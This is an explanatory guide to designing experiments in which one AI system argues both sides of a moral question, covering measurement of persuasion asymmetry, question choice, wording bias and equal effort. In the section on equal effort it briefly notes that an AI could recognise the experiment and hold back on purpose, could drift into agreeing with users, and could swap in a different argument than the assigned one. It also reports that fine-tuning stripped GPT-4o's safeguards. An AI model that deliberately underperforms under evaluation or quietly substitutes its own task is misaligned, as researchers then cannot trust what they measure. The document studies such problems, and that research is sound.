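# Both-sides persuasion tests for AI moral reasoning: how to design them

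## What a both-sides persuasion test measures

In a both-sides persuasion test, one AI system argues for two opposing answers to the same question, each before a separate group of people or separate judges, and researchers compare how well the two cases succeed. With moral questions, the aim is to find out whether the system's arguments have any force beyond its skill in presenting them. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) lists a similar idea for factual questions, "asymmetric persuasion", among the things worth measuring in an AI. It compares how well the AI can persuade people of true things with how well it can persuade them of anything at all. The moral version is harder to build and interpret because nobody can supply a list of true moral answers to use in the comparison.

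### Persuasion without an answer key

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, from lay people to professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts. This result doesn't show whether the conclusions the systems argued for were right. Champion debaters can win from either side of a motion, and AI systems that beat them presumably can too.

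Language models can change people's moral views too. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontological principles, on which some acts are wrong whatever good they bring about, and the other from utilitarian principles, on which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In the first study, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the versions. Each version strengthened people's inclination towards its own theory and left their inclination towards the rival theory roughly unchanged, and the shifts were still visible two weeks later. Because the same underlying model could move people towards either theory, a participant who came away convinced could not have used that experience to tell which theory was better.

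With a question of arithmetic or history, a researcher can look up the answer and see whether the AI led people towards it. Researchers can't do this with moral questions, because opinion polls only record what people think, and moral philosophers disagree about most of the cases anyone would want to test. Davidson (2023), in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, proposed using AI to discover manipulative techniques so that people can learn to spot them. Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, describes the aim as an AI that can point out arguments that persuade people whether or not the conclusion is true. Wei Dai, a writer on the forum LessWrong, replied to Davidson by asking whether the proposal works in philosophy, where no one has a list of statements known to be true or false. Finnveden is hopeful that methods that work on questions with known answers will also work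 on questions without them, though he grants that areas such as ethics pose an added difficulty. A both-sides test avoids the need for a list of known answers by comparing the AI with itself.

### Arguing the opposite as well

A both-sides test needs a system that can take any conclusion, including a moral one, and produce the most convincing arguments for it for a given audience. Wei Dai, quoted in Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020), imagines such a system, and people have mostly discussed this ability as a danger. In the test, researchers have the AI argue for a moral claim, then argue against it with the same effort to comparable people. Fluency, patience and a good memory for examples should help both cases about equally, so subtracting one result from the other largely removes their effect. Any remaining difference must come from something that differs between the two sides, which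 may include the quality of the available reasons.

The intuition behind this comes from Scott Alexander's blog essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, which divides the means of winning a dispute into symmetric and asymmetric weapons. A symmetric weapon works as well for the side that is wrong as for the side that is right. Examples include violence, rhetoric and stirring documentaries. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research the company paid for. Alexander expects both films to convince viewers if the film-makers are equally good, regardless of the facts. A side that relies on symmetric weapons will win about half the time, and only "by coincidence".

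Alexander gives logical debate as an example of an asymmetric weapon, one that is stronger in the hands of the side that is right. That side can produce better evidence, cite more experts, and "invoke more compelling moral principles". Only the last advantage extends the idea to ethics. It depends on the assumption that better moral positions have better arguments, and that listeners can to some degree tell the difference.

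Alexander claims this advantage only in ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he allows that such conditions may never occur. He also calls truth a weak signal, and likens the human mind to a delicate instrument taking a reading in a hurricane. If good reasons add only a little to what rhetoric can do alone, the difference researchers are looking for will be small compared with the total shift in opinion, and a slight imbalance elsewhere in the experiment can obscure it.

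LessWrong's reference entry *Asymmetric Weapons* records Davis Kingsley's warning that a weapon can also be asymmetric in favour of the wrong side. Appeals to self-interest are a plausible example. They help whichever position requires less of the listener, which in a dispute about meat is the position that lets people keep eating what they like.

### The premise of AI debate

The idea that truth has an advantage in argument also appears in AI safety research. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game to help people supervise AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends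 on what the paper calls its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Their illustration is a dispute about a photograph that the judge cannot see. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat, whose green eye is at the centre of a certain small rectangle. Bob lies, saying that it shows a dog on a lawn and that the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice answers that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to invent another detail that fits everything already said, while Alice only has to describe the photograph. The dispute narrows until it depends on a single pixel, which Alice can reveal.

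Irving and colleagues tested a simpler version on pictures of handwritten digits, with software in every role. An image classifier given six randomly chosen pixels identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a lying player each declared a digit in advance and then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the classifier picked the honest player's digit 88.9% of the time. The result supports the central claim in a setting where players cannot fake the evidence and the right answer is known. The three authors write that whether the claim holds in any other setting is an empirical question. They point to moral questions as a case where it is easy to doubt the claim, because a judge may start with a mistaken moral sentiment that no argument will change.

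A both-sides persuasion test relies on this premise more heavily than a debate does. A debate includes an opponent who can rebut each argument, but in the simplest both-sides test each group hears one case and no second AI answers it. Any advantage for the better side therefore has to appear without a rebuttal, apart from objections people raise themselves in conversation. The debaters in the 2018 work could also choose their answers, and could even agree, whereas an AI in a both-sides test argues for the side it is given and may do so well or badly.

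### Arms, effects, audience members and judges

Suppose researchers want to test the claim "it is morally wrong to eat animals raised without suffering". This wording excludes the cruelty of intensive farming, so the question is whether it is wrong to kill and eat an animal even if it had a good life. People rate the claim from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), and most start near 25. This starting view is the *prior attitude*.

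The researchers then randomly divide people into three groups. The *pro arm* talks with an AI that argues for the claim, the *con arm* talks with the same AI arguing against it, and the *control arm* talks with the AI about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the claim again. People often give a slightly different answer when asked the same question twice, so the researchers use the control arm to measure how much ratings change without any argument.

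The *persuasive effect* of an arm is the average movement towards the side the AI argued for, relative to the change in the control arm. The *persuasion asymmetry* is the persuasive effect of the pro arm minus that of the con arm. For example, if all three arms start at an average of 25, and the control arm ends at 27, the pro arm at 37 and the con arm at 19, then the pro arm ends 10 points above the control arm and the con arm ends 8 points below it. Their persuasive effects are therefore 10 and 8, and the asymmetry is 2 points in favour of the claim.

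Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, applied the core of this design to factual claims. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against it. They chose unsure people because believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, so an experiment that talked believers down and sceptics up would have compared two different kinds of person. They reasoned that greater movement toward true claims would be a hopeful sign for public knowledge, but found about equal movement in both directions on average.

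An experiment on moral judgement shows why the side should be assigned at random. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate wrongful acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale of immorality. Each person discussed four of the acts with a persuading chatbot and four with a neutral one. Ratings did not change after the neutral conversations. When the persuading chatbot argued for a stricter judgement, ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 on average, and when it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.49 to 7.10. The rise was about three times the fall, but the two can't be compared directly because the chatbot chose its side based on the participant's first rating. It argued for strictness if that rating was below the midpoint, for leniency if it was above, and for a randomly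 chosen side if it was at the midpoint. The two changes therefore come from different acts and different starting points. The study is good evidence that a chatbot can push moral ratings either way, but it does not measure persuasion asymmetry in the sense needed here.

So far the people in the experiment have been *audience members*, whose attitudes the researchers measure before and after they hear the AI. Researchers can instead ask a *judge*, who may be a person or another AI model, to decide which side argued better or which answer is right. The two measures can give different results, because someone may admire an argument without changing their mind. In the conspiracy experiment, participants who heard the AI promote a theory rated its arguments more highly than participants who heard it debunk one, although beliefs moved about as far in both groups. If Costello and colleagues had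 used only those ratings, they would have reported an advantage for conspiracy theories that the changes in belief don't support.

### Other causes of an asymmetry

Suppose a test of the claim about meat does produce a clear asymmetry. Whether that could ever be evidence of moral insight is a separate question, and it arises only once the researchers have dealt with the more ordinary explanations:

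- The AI may have made unequal effort, writing a wholehearted case for one side and a hedged, apologetic case for the other.
- The two arms may have had unequal room to move, since a person who starts at 25 can rise by 75 points and fall by only 25.
- Judges may have rewarded the side they already preferred, so that a panel of contented meat-eaters favours the con case whatever the AI says.
- The arguments may have been more familiar on one side, and people who have heard the usual defences of meat since childhood have less to learn from hearing them again.
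- One case may have smuggled in factual claims, for instance that animals on well-run farms suffer after all, which changes a person's picture of farming and leaves the moral question untouched.
- The wording may have favoured one side, through the phrasing of the claim or the point of view from which the AI told its examples.

Factual claims slipped into a moral argument deserve particular suspicion, because these systems seem to persuade largely by giving information. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* reports that, in an earlier study by Hackenburg's group, the amount of information in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, whichever strategy the researchers had told the model to follow. A moral position could therefore win just because it comes with more quotable facts.

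Wording can sway AI judges as well as human ones. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on stories whose moral conflict stayed the same while the telling changed. The models' verdicts were fairly stable under superficial edits but shifted a good deal when the point of view changed.

These causes can also offset each other. Most people have three times as much room to move towards the claim about meat as away from it, but a panel of meat-eating judges would lean against the claim. An asymmetry near zero may therefore be the result of two biases cancelling out, so researchers have as much reason to check a null result as a large asymmetry.

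## Choosing the moral questions and wording the two sides

Researchers can deal with some of these causes before the AI argues anything. If a question favors one side, or the two sides aren't opposites, one case starts with an advantage that the AI can't remove by arguing both sides equally hard.

### Contested and near-consensus questions

A question set needs both contested and near-consensus moral questions. A question is contested when a large share of people hold each answer, such as whether it is acceptable to help a dying parent end their life. It is near-consensus when almost everyone gives the same answer, such as whether it is acceptable to take a short cut in a marathon.

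Contested questions give each case a fair chance and leave people room to shift their views in either direction. But if the two cases persuade about equally well, the result is hard to interpret. The AI's arguments may persuade only through their presentation, or the reasons on the two sides may be about equally good, which could be why people disagree. Near-consensus questions help to tell these explanations apart. If an AI's case against cheating persuades no better than its case for cheating, even after researchers allow for people's starting views, the test is probably not sensitive enough to detect an advantage on harder questions.

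Near-consensus questions would not be enough on their own, because the popular answer could win just because people already sympathize with it, and majorities have been wrong about morality before. Researchers should therefore report results on near-consensus questions separately and use them mainly to check that the test works.

To find contested questions, researchers can collect ratings in advance and keep the items whose average is near the middle of the scale. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) did this for a supplementary experiment in their study of whether persuading an AI agent changes how it does later, unrelated work. They took two cases from MoralExceptQA, a set of questions about when people may break an accepted rule. In both, someone jumps the queue at a deli, in one case to refill a drink of tap water and in the other to join a spouse who is already ordering. On a scale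 from 0 to 1, people rated the permissibility of the two cases at 0.35 and 0.70 on average, which left room to shift the model's judgement.

If half of people rate a claim 0 and half rate it 100, the average is 50 even though nobody is undecided. Researchers therefore need to look at the spread of ratings as well as the average, and to collect ratings from the kind of people who will take part. Human ratings are also a poor guide to an AI audience's initial views, so Jeong and colleagues asked the model for its own judgement before trying to change it.

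### Existing pools of questions

The largest ready-made pool of moral questions is MoralChoice. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues built it to survey language models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). Each case describes a situation and two possible actions, and the cases cover ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not break your promises". In the 687 low-ambiguity cases, one action is clearly better, as when a driver can either slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. In the 680 high-ambiguity cases, both actions are open to objection. Scherrer and colleagues give the total as 1,767, but the two groups add up to 1,367. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which reuses the set, also gives 1,367.

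For the low-ambiguity part of MoralChoice, GPT-4 drafted 1,142 cases, and three annotators judged whether each had a clearly preferable action. For the high-ambiguity part, the researchers wrote 100 cases by hand, had an older OpenAI model produce 2,000 more in the same style, and removed duplicates and incoherent ones. The label "high-ambiguity" therefore reflects how they designed the cases and doesn't guarantee that people are evenly divided on them. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), one of the two actions fits common sense better even in these cases. Anyone who wants contested questions from MoralChoice should have people rate the cases first.

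Current AI models are not evenly divided on the high-ambiguity cases either. In 2023, most of the 28 models that Scherrer and colleagues surveyed were uncertain about these cases. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 302 of them to 22 models and found that 19 leaned towards keeping the rule. Newer releases from most companies leaned further that way. A panel of AI judges could therefore favour one side of a question that the test's designers considered open.

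In some of the low-ambiguity cases, nobody could seriously argue for the worse action. In one, a surgeon either follows the correct procedures or makes a critical mistake. People don't choose to make mistakes, so an AI assigned to that side has nothing to defend. The marathon shortcut is more useful because someone could argue that it harms nobody, and at least seven of the 28 models in the 2023 survey strongly preferred taking it.

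For *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected stories that psychologists had already written for experiments. Their set includes 62 stories about whether an act was morally permissible, with yes-or-no answers from 25 people for each. Opinion was divided on 29 stories, with 40% to 60% answering yes. A clear majority said yes on 23 and no on 10, so the set contains both contested and more settled questions. The stories also vary in known ways, such as whether a death is a means of saving others or a side effect.

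But 62 stories is a small pool, and 25 answers give only a rough estimate of opinion on each one. When opinion is evenly divided, the margin of error with 25 people is about 20 percentage points, so a story in the 40–60% band could belong well outside it. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) used 78 dilemmas, 56 of which have about 309 human responses each. People wrote these responses in their own words, however, so researchers would have to code them before averaging them.

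Researchers can also combine questions from several sources. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) drew 200 questions from MoralChoice, 50 from MoCa and 50 from a set of contentious opinion questions. They then dropped every question on which any of their four models changed its answer when the question was reworded, which left 145. This removes questions whose answers depend on wording, but it probably also removes many on which a model was most evenly split between answers.

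### Fixed questions or participants' own

Researchers can ask each participant to name an issue they are unsure about, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did in their 2026 experiment on conspiracy theories, rather than use a fixed list. This finds undecided people efficiently, and people may think harder about an issue they picked.

Letting participants choose their own issues causes more problems with moral questions than it did with conspiracy theories, where "for" and "against" mean the same thing for every participant. One person may ask whether it is wrong to miss a cousin's wedding, and another whether it is acceptable to lie to a landlord. If the AI is 6 points better at arguing for the stricter answer, the asymmetry will be +6 for the first issue and −6 for the second, which average to zero. Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance that the pro side is always the stricter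 answer, but some issues have no stricter answer. Researchers also can't check the wording of questions they haven't seen.

Fixed questions allow careful wording and repeat experiments, but many participants will already have settled views on them. A reasonable compromise is to write a list of perhaps 60 claims, have each participant rate a dozen, and assign them one they are undecided about. The result then applies to undecided people, who may be easier to persuade than others.

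### Opposites with no middle ground

Two claims are *contradictories* if exactly one of them must be true. They are *contraries* if they can't both be true but could both be false. "It is wrong to eat animals raised without suffering" and "it is permissible to eat animals raised without suffering" are contradictories, because an act is permissible if and only if it isn't wrong. "Wrong" and "admirable" are contraries, and many people would call eating such animals permissible but not admirable.

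That middle ground weakens the side that argues for "admirable". Suppose that after a conversation with the AI, a person thinks there is a 30% chance that eating these animals is wrong, a 60% chance that it is permissible but unremarkable, and a 10% chance that it is admirable. The person then gives the AI's conclusion a 70% chance of being true if the AI argued that eating them is permissible, but only 10% if it argued that eating them is admirable. An AI arguing for "admirable" could answer every objection to eating meat and still fail to establish its conclusion.

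Pairs of actions can have the same problem. In one MoralChoice case, a terminally ill mother asks for help to die, and her child can either assist or refuse. The child must do one or the other, but "you ought to assist" and "you ought to refuse" are contraries, because both choices might be permissible. To get contradictory claims, researchers could have the AI argue first that assisting is wrong, and then that it is permissible.

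| The two sides | Can both be true? | Can both be false? | A view that causes trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating these animals is wrong / permissible | No | No | None |
| Eating these animals is wrong / admirable | No | Yes | It is permissible but unremarkable |
| You ought to help your mother die / you ought to refuse | No | Yes | Either choice is permissible |
| You should kill the deer you injured / you should drive away | No | Yes | You should call a vet |
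| People must protect their own privacy without excessive government mandates / governments and companies must do more | Yes | Yes | Everyone should do more |

The deer example in the table comes from MoralChoice. The privacy claims are one of five pairs that Jeong and colleagues used in their main experiment and described as mutually exclusive, but a person can accept both claims, so they are not even contraries. Another of their pairs, on whether social media platforms should be liable for users' harmful posts, is a contradiction.

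The two sides should also apply to the same circumstances. Someone arguing that eating animals is permissible could point to a person who would otherwise starve, and win without saying anything about ordinary meals. Adding "when other good food is available" to both claims prevents this.

The question that follows the argument can also favour a side. In their deli experiment, Jeong and colleagues asked the model whether the reason for jumping the queue was strong enough to outweigh the unfairness, and told it that cases of mere convenience would usually be impermissible. They also told it not to assume that all queue-jumping is wrong, but both of their cases look like convenience. This matters less in a study of an agent's later behaviour, but in a both-sides test the wording would help the side arguing that the act was wrong.

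### Agreement bias and reversed wording

People tend to agree with a statement just because someone has put it to them. If this *agreement bias* stays constant, it doesn't affect the change in a person's ratings, because someone who adds 6 points to every rating adds them both before and after the conversation.

The conversation itself may make people more agreeable, which can create a false asymmetry. Suppose the AI's arguments move people by 8 points in each direction, so the true asymmetry is zero, but a persuasive conversation also raises agreement with any statement by 2 points compared with the control conversation. If everyone rates "eating these animals is wrong", agreement rises by 8 + 2 = 10 points in the pro arm and falls by only 8 − 2 = 6 in the con arm. The researchers would report an asymmetry of 4 points in favour of the claim.

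If everyone instead rated "eating these animals is permissible", the same bias would produce an asymmetry of 4 points in the opposite direction. The usual remedy is to word half the items each way and reverse the scores of one half before averaging, so that the two errors cancel. A safer design is to prepare both wordings of every item and randomly assign each participant one to use for both ratings, because the claims worded one way may otherwise differ from the rest in some other respect. "Permissible" works better than "not wrong" because people easily misread negatives.

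A small pilot can estimate agreement bias. If one group gives the "wrong" wording an average of 31 and a similar group gives the "permissible" wording 81, the averages add up to 112 instead of the 100 expected without the bias, so each is about 6 points too high. This estimate is only valid if people treat the two words as exact opposites, and some may take "permissible" to mean "legal".

AI judges need similar checks for a different reason, since the format of a question and the order of its options can change their answers. Scherrer and colleagues tested each case in six forms, combining three question templates with both orders of the two actions. Wang and Koch reworded a sample of their dilemmas twice. A model's most likely answer on a seven-point scale stayed the same across all three versions for only 50–75% of these dilemmas, though the models still ranked the dilemmas in much the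 same order.

### Keeping factual and moral premises apart

Most moral arguments combine factual claims with claims about what matters. For example, an argument against eating well-treated animals might combine the factual premise that pigs form plans for the future with the moral premise that killing a creature with plans wrongs it. Researchers want to measure the effect of the moral premise alone.

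Researchers can use a shared fact sheet to separate the effect of facts from the effect of the AI's arguments. Before the first rating, everyone in all three arms reads the same page about how the animals live and die, what scientists know about their minds, and whether people can stay healthy without meat. The researchers then tell the AI to argue from this page and add no new factual claims. The first rating already reflects any effect of the facts on people's views, so that effect shouldn't count towards the change between ratings.

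A survey by Sauter and Schirmer suggests how much the description of a case can matter. They asked 132 people about 20 dilemmas, sometimes with a short addition to the text. Spelling out the good consequences of breaking a rule moved judgements towards breaking it by about 8 percentage points, describing the victims' suffering vividly by about 10, and replacing strangers with family members by about 12. They did not test fact sheets, and some of these additions are morally relevant in themselves. But these short additions moved people about as far as the whole conversation did in the earlier worked example about meat. If the AI can redescribe the case for one side, it can gain that much without offering a moral argument.

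Choosing which facts to include in a fact sheet can favour a side, so it is sensible to have a committed supporter of each side approve it. A sheet can also disadvantage moral views that depend heavily on facts. Barring new evidence about consequences weakens a utilitarian case about farming but has little effect on one based on animals' rights. Researchers can check whether the AI kept to the sheet by asking people a few factual questions before and after the conversation. If people in the pro arm change their beliefs about pigs' minds, the AI has gone beyond the sheet. Running some groups without a sheet would also show how much of an asymmetry between the sides depends on the facts.

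### Questions as a sample

If researchers test three moral questions on thousands of people and find an average asymmetry of 5 points, they have learned a lot about those three questions but very little about moral questions in general, because another three might have produced a different average.

The standard error, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be from the average for all such questions, is roughly

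√(τ²/Q + s²)

where Q is the number of questions, τ is the standard deviation of the true asymmetry from one question to another, and s is the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of people. Suppose τ is 6 points. If 9,000 people take part, with a third in each arm, one question per person and individual changes in rating that have a standard deviation of 20 points, then s is about 0.9.

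With three questions and 9,000 people, the standard error is about 3.6 points, so an asymmetry of 5 points could easily be an accident of which questions the researchers picked. Recruiting ten times as many people would only reduce the standard error to 3.5, while spreading the original 9,000 over 60 questions would reduce it to 1.2.

The analysis also has to treat the questions as a sample. Wang and Koch did this in one part of their study, when they estimated how far a view can be from a model's own before the model stops moving towards it. They repeatedly drew new samples from their dilemmas and recalculated the estimate, so that its margin of error reflected which dilemmas happened to be in the set. Counting near-copies as separate questions would make that margin too small. Some of the MoCa stories differ by only a few words, and the two deli cases are arguably one question about queue-jumping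 with two excuses.

Researchers who want to make claims about moral reasoning more broadly should list the areas they mean to cover, write many claims in each, and select from them at random before they see any results. MoralChoice covers ways of breaking ten familiar rules, so even a test that used all 1,367 of its cases would provide little evidence of how a model reasons about dividing scarce resources or what people owe to future generations.

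## Getting equal effort from the AI on both sides

Even when two claims are exact opposites and neutrally worded, the AI may argue harder for one of them. It could refuse to argue for the other, hedge, switch to defending the first, or write shorter and vaguer replies. It could also recognise that it is in an experiment and hold back on purpose. Any of these could make one claim more persuasive even if the reasons for it are no stronger.

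### Refusals and changes of side

The first check is for *compliance*, meaning whether the AI argued for the side the researchers assigned. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which researchers can adapt for this purpose. One model tries to persuade a simulated user of a claim over three rounds. An evaluator model reads the conversation and judges whether the latest message tries to persuade the user. A separate check identifies refusals, so each message counts as an attempt, a non-attempt or a refusal. A weak argument still counts as an attempt, because the evaluator judges only whether the message seems intended to persuade.

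Kowal and colleagues ran the evaluation on 600 topics. Every model they compared argued for all the harmless facts and opinions. On controversial topics, only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused. Newer models may refuse on different topics, so researchers should test the model they plan to use on both sides of their own questions. In the published results, the AI always argued for the claim, to a user whose belief in it started at 20 or below on a 100-point scale. The results therefore don't show whether a model would argue against the same claim as readily.

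Non-attempts are harder to spot than refusals. When Kowal and colleagues told Qwen3-32b to argue for posing as a teenager online to exploit minors, it defended undercover police operations instead. In the test about meat, an AI assigned to argue that eating well-treated animals is permissible might argue only that people who eat them aren't bad people. To catch this, researchers can show the evaluator each message without the assignment and ask which of the two claims the message supports, if either.

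The evaluator agreed with the majority view of three human labellers on 84% of messages, and on 81% of those about controversial topics. The sample was a demanding test because the researchers had deliberately included as many as they could of the rare messages that didn't attempt persuasion. Results also vary somewhat by evaluator. On the most harmful topics, five evaluators put GPT-4o's rate of persuasion attempts between 56% and 65% for the same conversations. A both-sides test should use the same evaluator for both sides, and people should check a sample from each.

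Compliance can also drop during a conversation. Over ten rounds, models tried to persuade less often as they drifted off topic or began agreeing with the user. In the test about meat, most people start near 25, so an AI that starts agreeing with them would weaken the pro arm more than the con arm. Researchers should score every round and keep conversations short.

The control arm needs the same check. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) adapted the evaluation to detect persuasion by models that nobody had told to persuade. If the AI in the control arm is supposed to discuss gardening but starts recommending a vegetarian diet, the control arm no longer measures how much views change without argument.

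Researchers could reduce refusals by retraining the model. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, its refusal rates on five kinds of seriously harmful topic fell from 9–39% to at most 2%. But a both-sides test would then measure the retrained model rather than the original, and the retraining might also have changed how well the model argues.

### Hedging and lopsided replies

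A model can comply on both sides and still fill one case with phrases such as "although" and "critics would say". Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an evaluation that looks for this kind of imbalance. It gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, with the two requests in each pair coming from opposing political perspectives. Another model then grades the replies on three criteria:

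- *Even-handedness* is whether the two replies are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.
- *Opposing perspectives* is whether a reply acknowledges the other side through caveats or counterarguments.
- *Refusals* are replies that decline the request.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 Maverick scored 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

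A moral test still needs its own check, despite these high scores. The evaluation covers single replies, mostly about American politics, and its average doesn't show whether the lopsided pairs all lean the same way. Its purpose also differs, because Anthropic wants Claude to present balanced information and can welcome the 46% of Opus 4.1's replies that acknowledged opposing views. In a persuasion test, those caveats weaken the assigned case, and they bias the result if one side has more of them. Researchers should therefore count hedges per hundred words in each arm and report the difference.

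Researchers can also ask people to read the cases for both sides of a question and say which writer tried harder. These raters should not know what the researchers expect or which answer the model favours. Comparing two cases is probably more reliable than scoring each out of 100. When Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade with varying intensity, their evaluator identified the intended level for 86% of GPT-4o's messages on the coarsest scale, but for 2% on a 100-point scale. Raters may also see more effort in a case they agree with, so each pair needs raters from both sides of the question.

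Researchers need to remove refusals and replies that switch sides before comparing effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs when grading even-handedness, compared with 85% agreement among people in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful without doing what was requested.

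### Length and speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their comparison of AI systems with expert persuaders, tested how much less persuasive an AI is when it has to write less and reply more slowly. Champion debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. After 43 of the debaters practised against the AI using a coaching tool, the AI still moved people 4.1 percentage points further than they did. The researchers also tested a restricted AI that wrote about 55 words per message and waited 92 seconds before replying. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

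Comparing the AI with and without the restrictions is more useful for a both-sides test. The restrictions reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, from roughly 14, even though its conversations had about as many turns. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more checkable claims were more persuasive, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

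The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects, and it doesn't prove that the claims themselves did the persuading. As a rough estimate, if the whole loss came from having fewer claims, and each halving of their number caused the same loss, then each halving would account for about 2.6 points. An AI that offered half as many facts in the con arm could therefore produce an asymmetry of about 2.6 points even if its arguments were otherwise equally good, which is more than the 2-point asymmetry in the first worked example about meat.

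Researchers should count words and checkable claims in both arms, and they can't assume that an instruction about length will be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models followed word limits only loosely, with some consistently writing too much and others too little. They corrected this by giving the model a new target each day:

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the average length they wanted by the end, p is the share of the planned sample they had already collected, M is the model's average length so far, and ℓ is the target for the next day. If researchers want an average of 150 words in both arms, and the con arm is averaging 180 after 40% of the conversations, its next target is (150 − 0.4 × 180) / 0.6 = 130 words. The pro arm gets its own daily target, based on the same final average.

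### When the AI argues against its own view

A model may comply fully, at equal length and without extra hedging, and still argue less persuasively for an answer it wouldn't normally give. Its *default view* is the answer it gives consistently when nobody has assigned it a side. Carro and colleagues tested whether a model's default view affects how well it argues.

The researchers began by asking OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash how they would act in 300 scenarios. The models had to take a clear position in at most 50 words. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers took its most common answer as its default view. They kept only the 145 questions on which rewording changed no model's answer. They consider this a fairly weak way of measuring what a model believes, but a both-sides test only requires knowing which answer the model tends to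 give.

The four models then debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In one format, both debaters wrote their arguments for each round at the same time. Every pair of models debated each question twice, swapping sides the second time, and the judge read each debate with the arguments in both orders. This made 12 debates and 24 verdicts per question.

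In another format, the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying, and the judge favoured the second debater in five of the six pairings. Swapping the order afterwards couldn't fix this, because the second debater's replies depended on what the first had written. If a judge in a both-sides test reads two cases together, the AI should write them independently.

The researchers summarised the verdicts with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The probability that a debater with rating E₁ beats one with rating E₂ is

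1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. In the simultaneous debates, o3 had the highest overall rating, at about 111, and Gemini 2.0 Flash the lowest, at about −88. To test the effect of default views, the researchers treated each model as two players, one arguing for its default view and the other against it. All four models had a higher rating when they argued for their default view.

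The same pattern appeared when a single model argued to a judge who asked questions, with no opponent. This setup is closer to a both-sides test, in which nobody rebuts the AI. If a model argues more persuasively for its default views, someone running a both-sides test could mistake the model's own leaning for stronger reasons on one side.

The results reversed when the researchers asked about the quality of the arguments. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for its default view and one against it, without being told which was which. It tended to rate the argument against the default view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

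### Why the two results conflict

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may explain the conflict. Lying takes people more mental effort than telling the truth, and their lies are often longer and more elaborate, which readers could mistake for quality. The researchers doubt whether this applies to AI, and their limit of about 200 words per turn left little room for longer stories.

It seems more likely that the two methods measured different things. The debate judge had to choose the right answer, and it usually chose the same one whoever was arguing. If its own view matched the debaters' default views, those views would have won more often even if the arguments for them were no better. GPT-5-chat graded particular qualities of the arguments, so it could rate one argument above another without judging its conclusion correct.

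The questions probably made this worse. One is whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. A model arguing yes could write the more inventive case, with more examples, and still lose because the judge recognises dishonesty. Unpopular answers may also need more evidence. Either would explain both results even if the models tried just as hard on the side they disfavoured.

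If all the models have the same default view, the ratings can't separate the advantage of arguing for one's own view from the advantage of having the more popular or better-supported answer, even when the models swap sides and each argues for both answers. The examples in the study suggest that the four models often agreed.

### Using a second advocate

Researchers can separate these advantages by finding a second model with the opposite default view and having both models argue both sides. Suppose model A thinks it is wrong to eat well-treated animals and model B thinks it is permissible. If *v* is the advantage of the claim itself and *h* is the effect on the asymmetry of a model's default view, then

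A's asymmetry = v + h

B's asymmetry = v − h

Suppose A is 4 points more persuasive arguing for the claim than against it, and B is 2 points less persuasive arguing for it than against it. Then v is (4 − 2)/2 = 1 point and h is (4 + 2)/2 = 3 points, so 3 of A's 4 points came from its default view. This assumes that default views affect both models equally, which researchers can test by adding more models.

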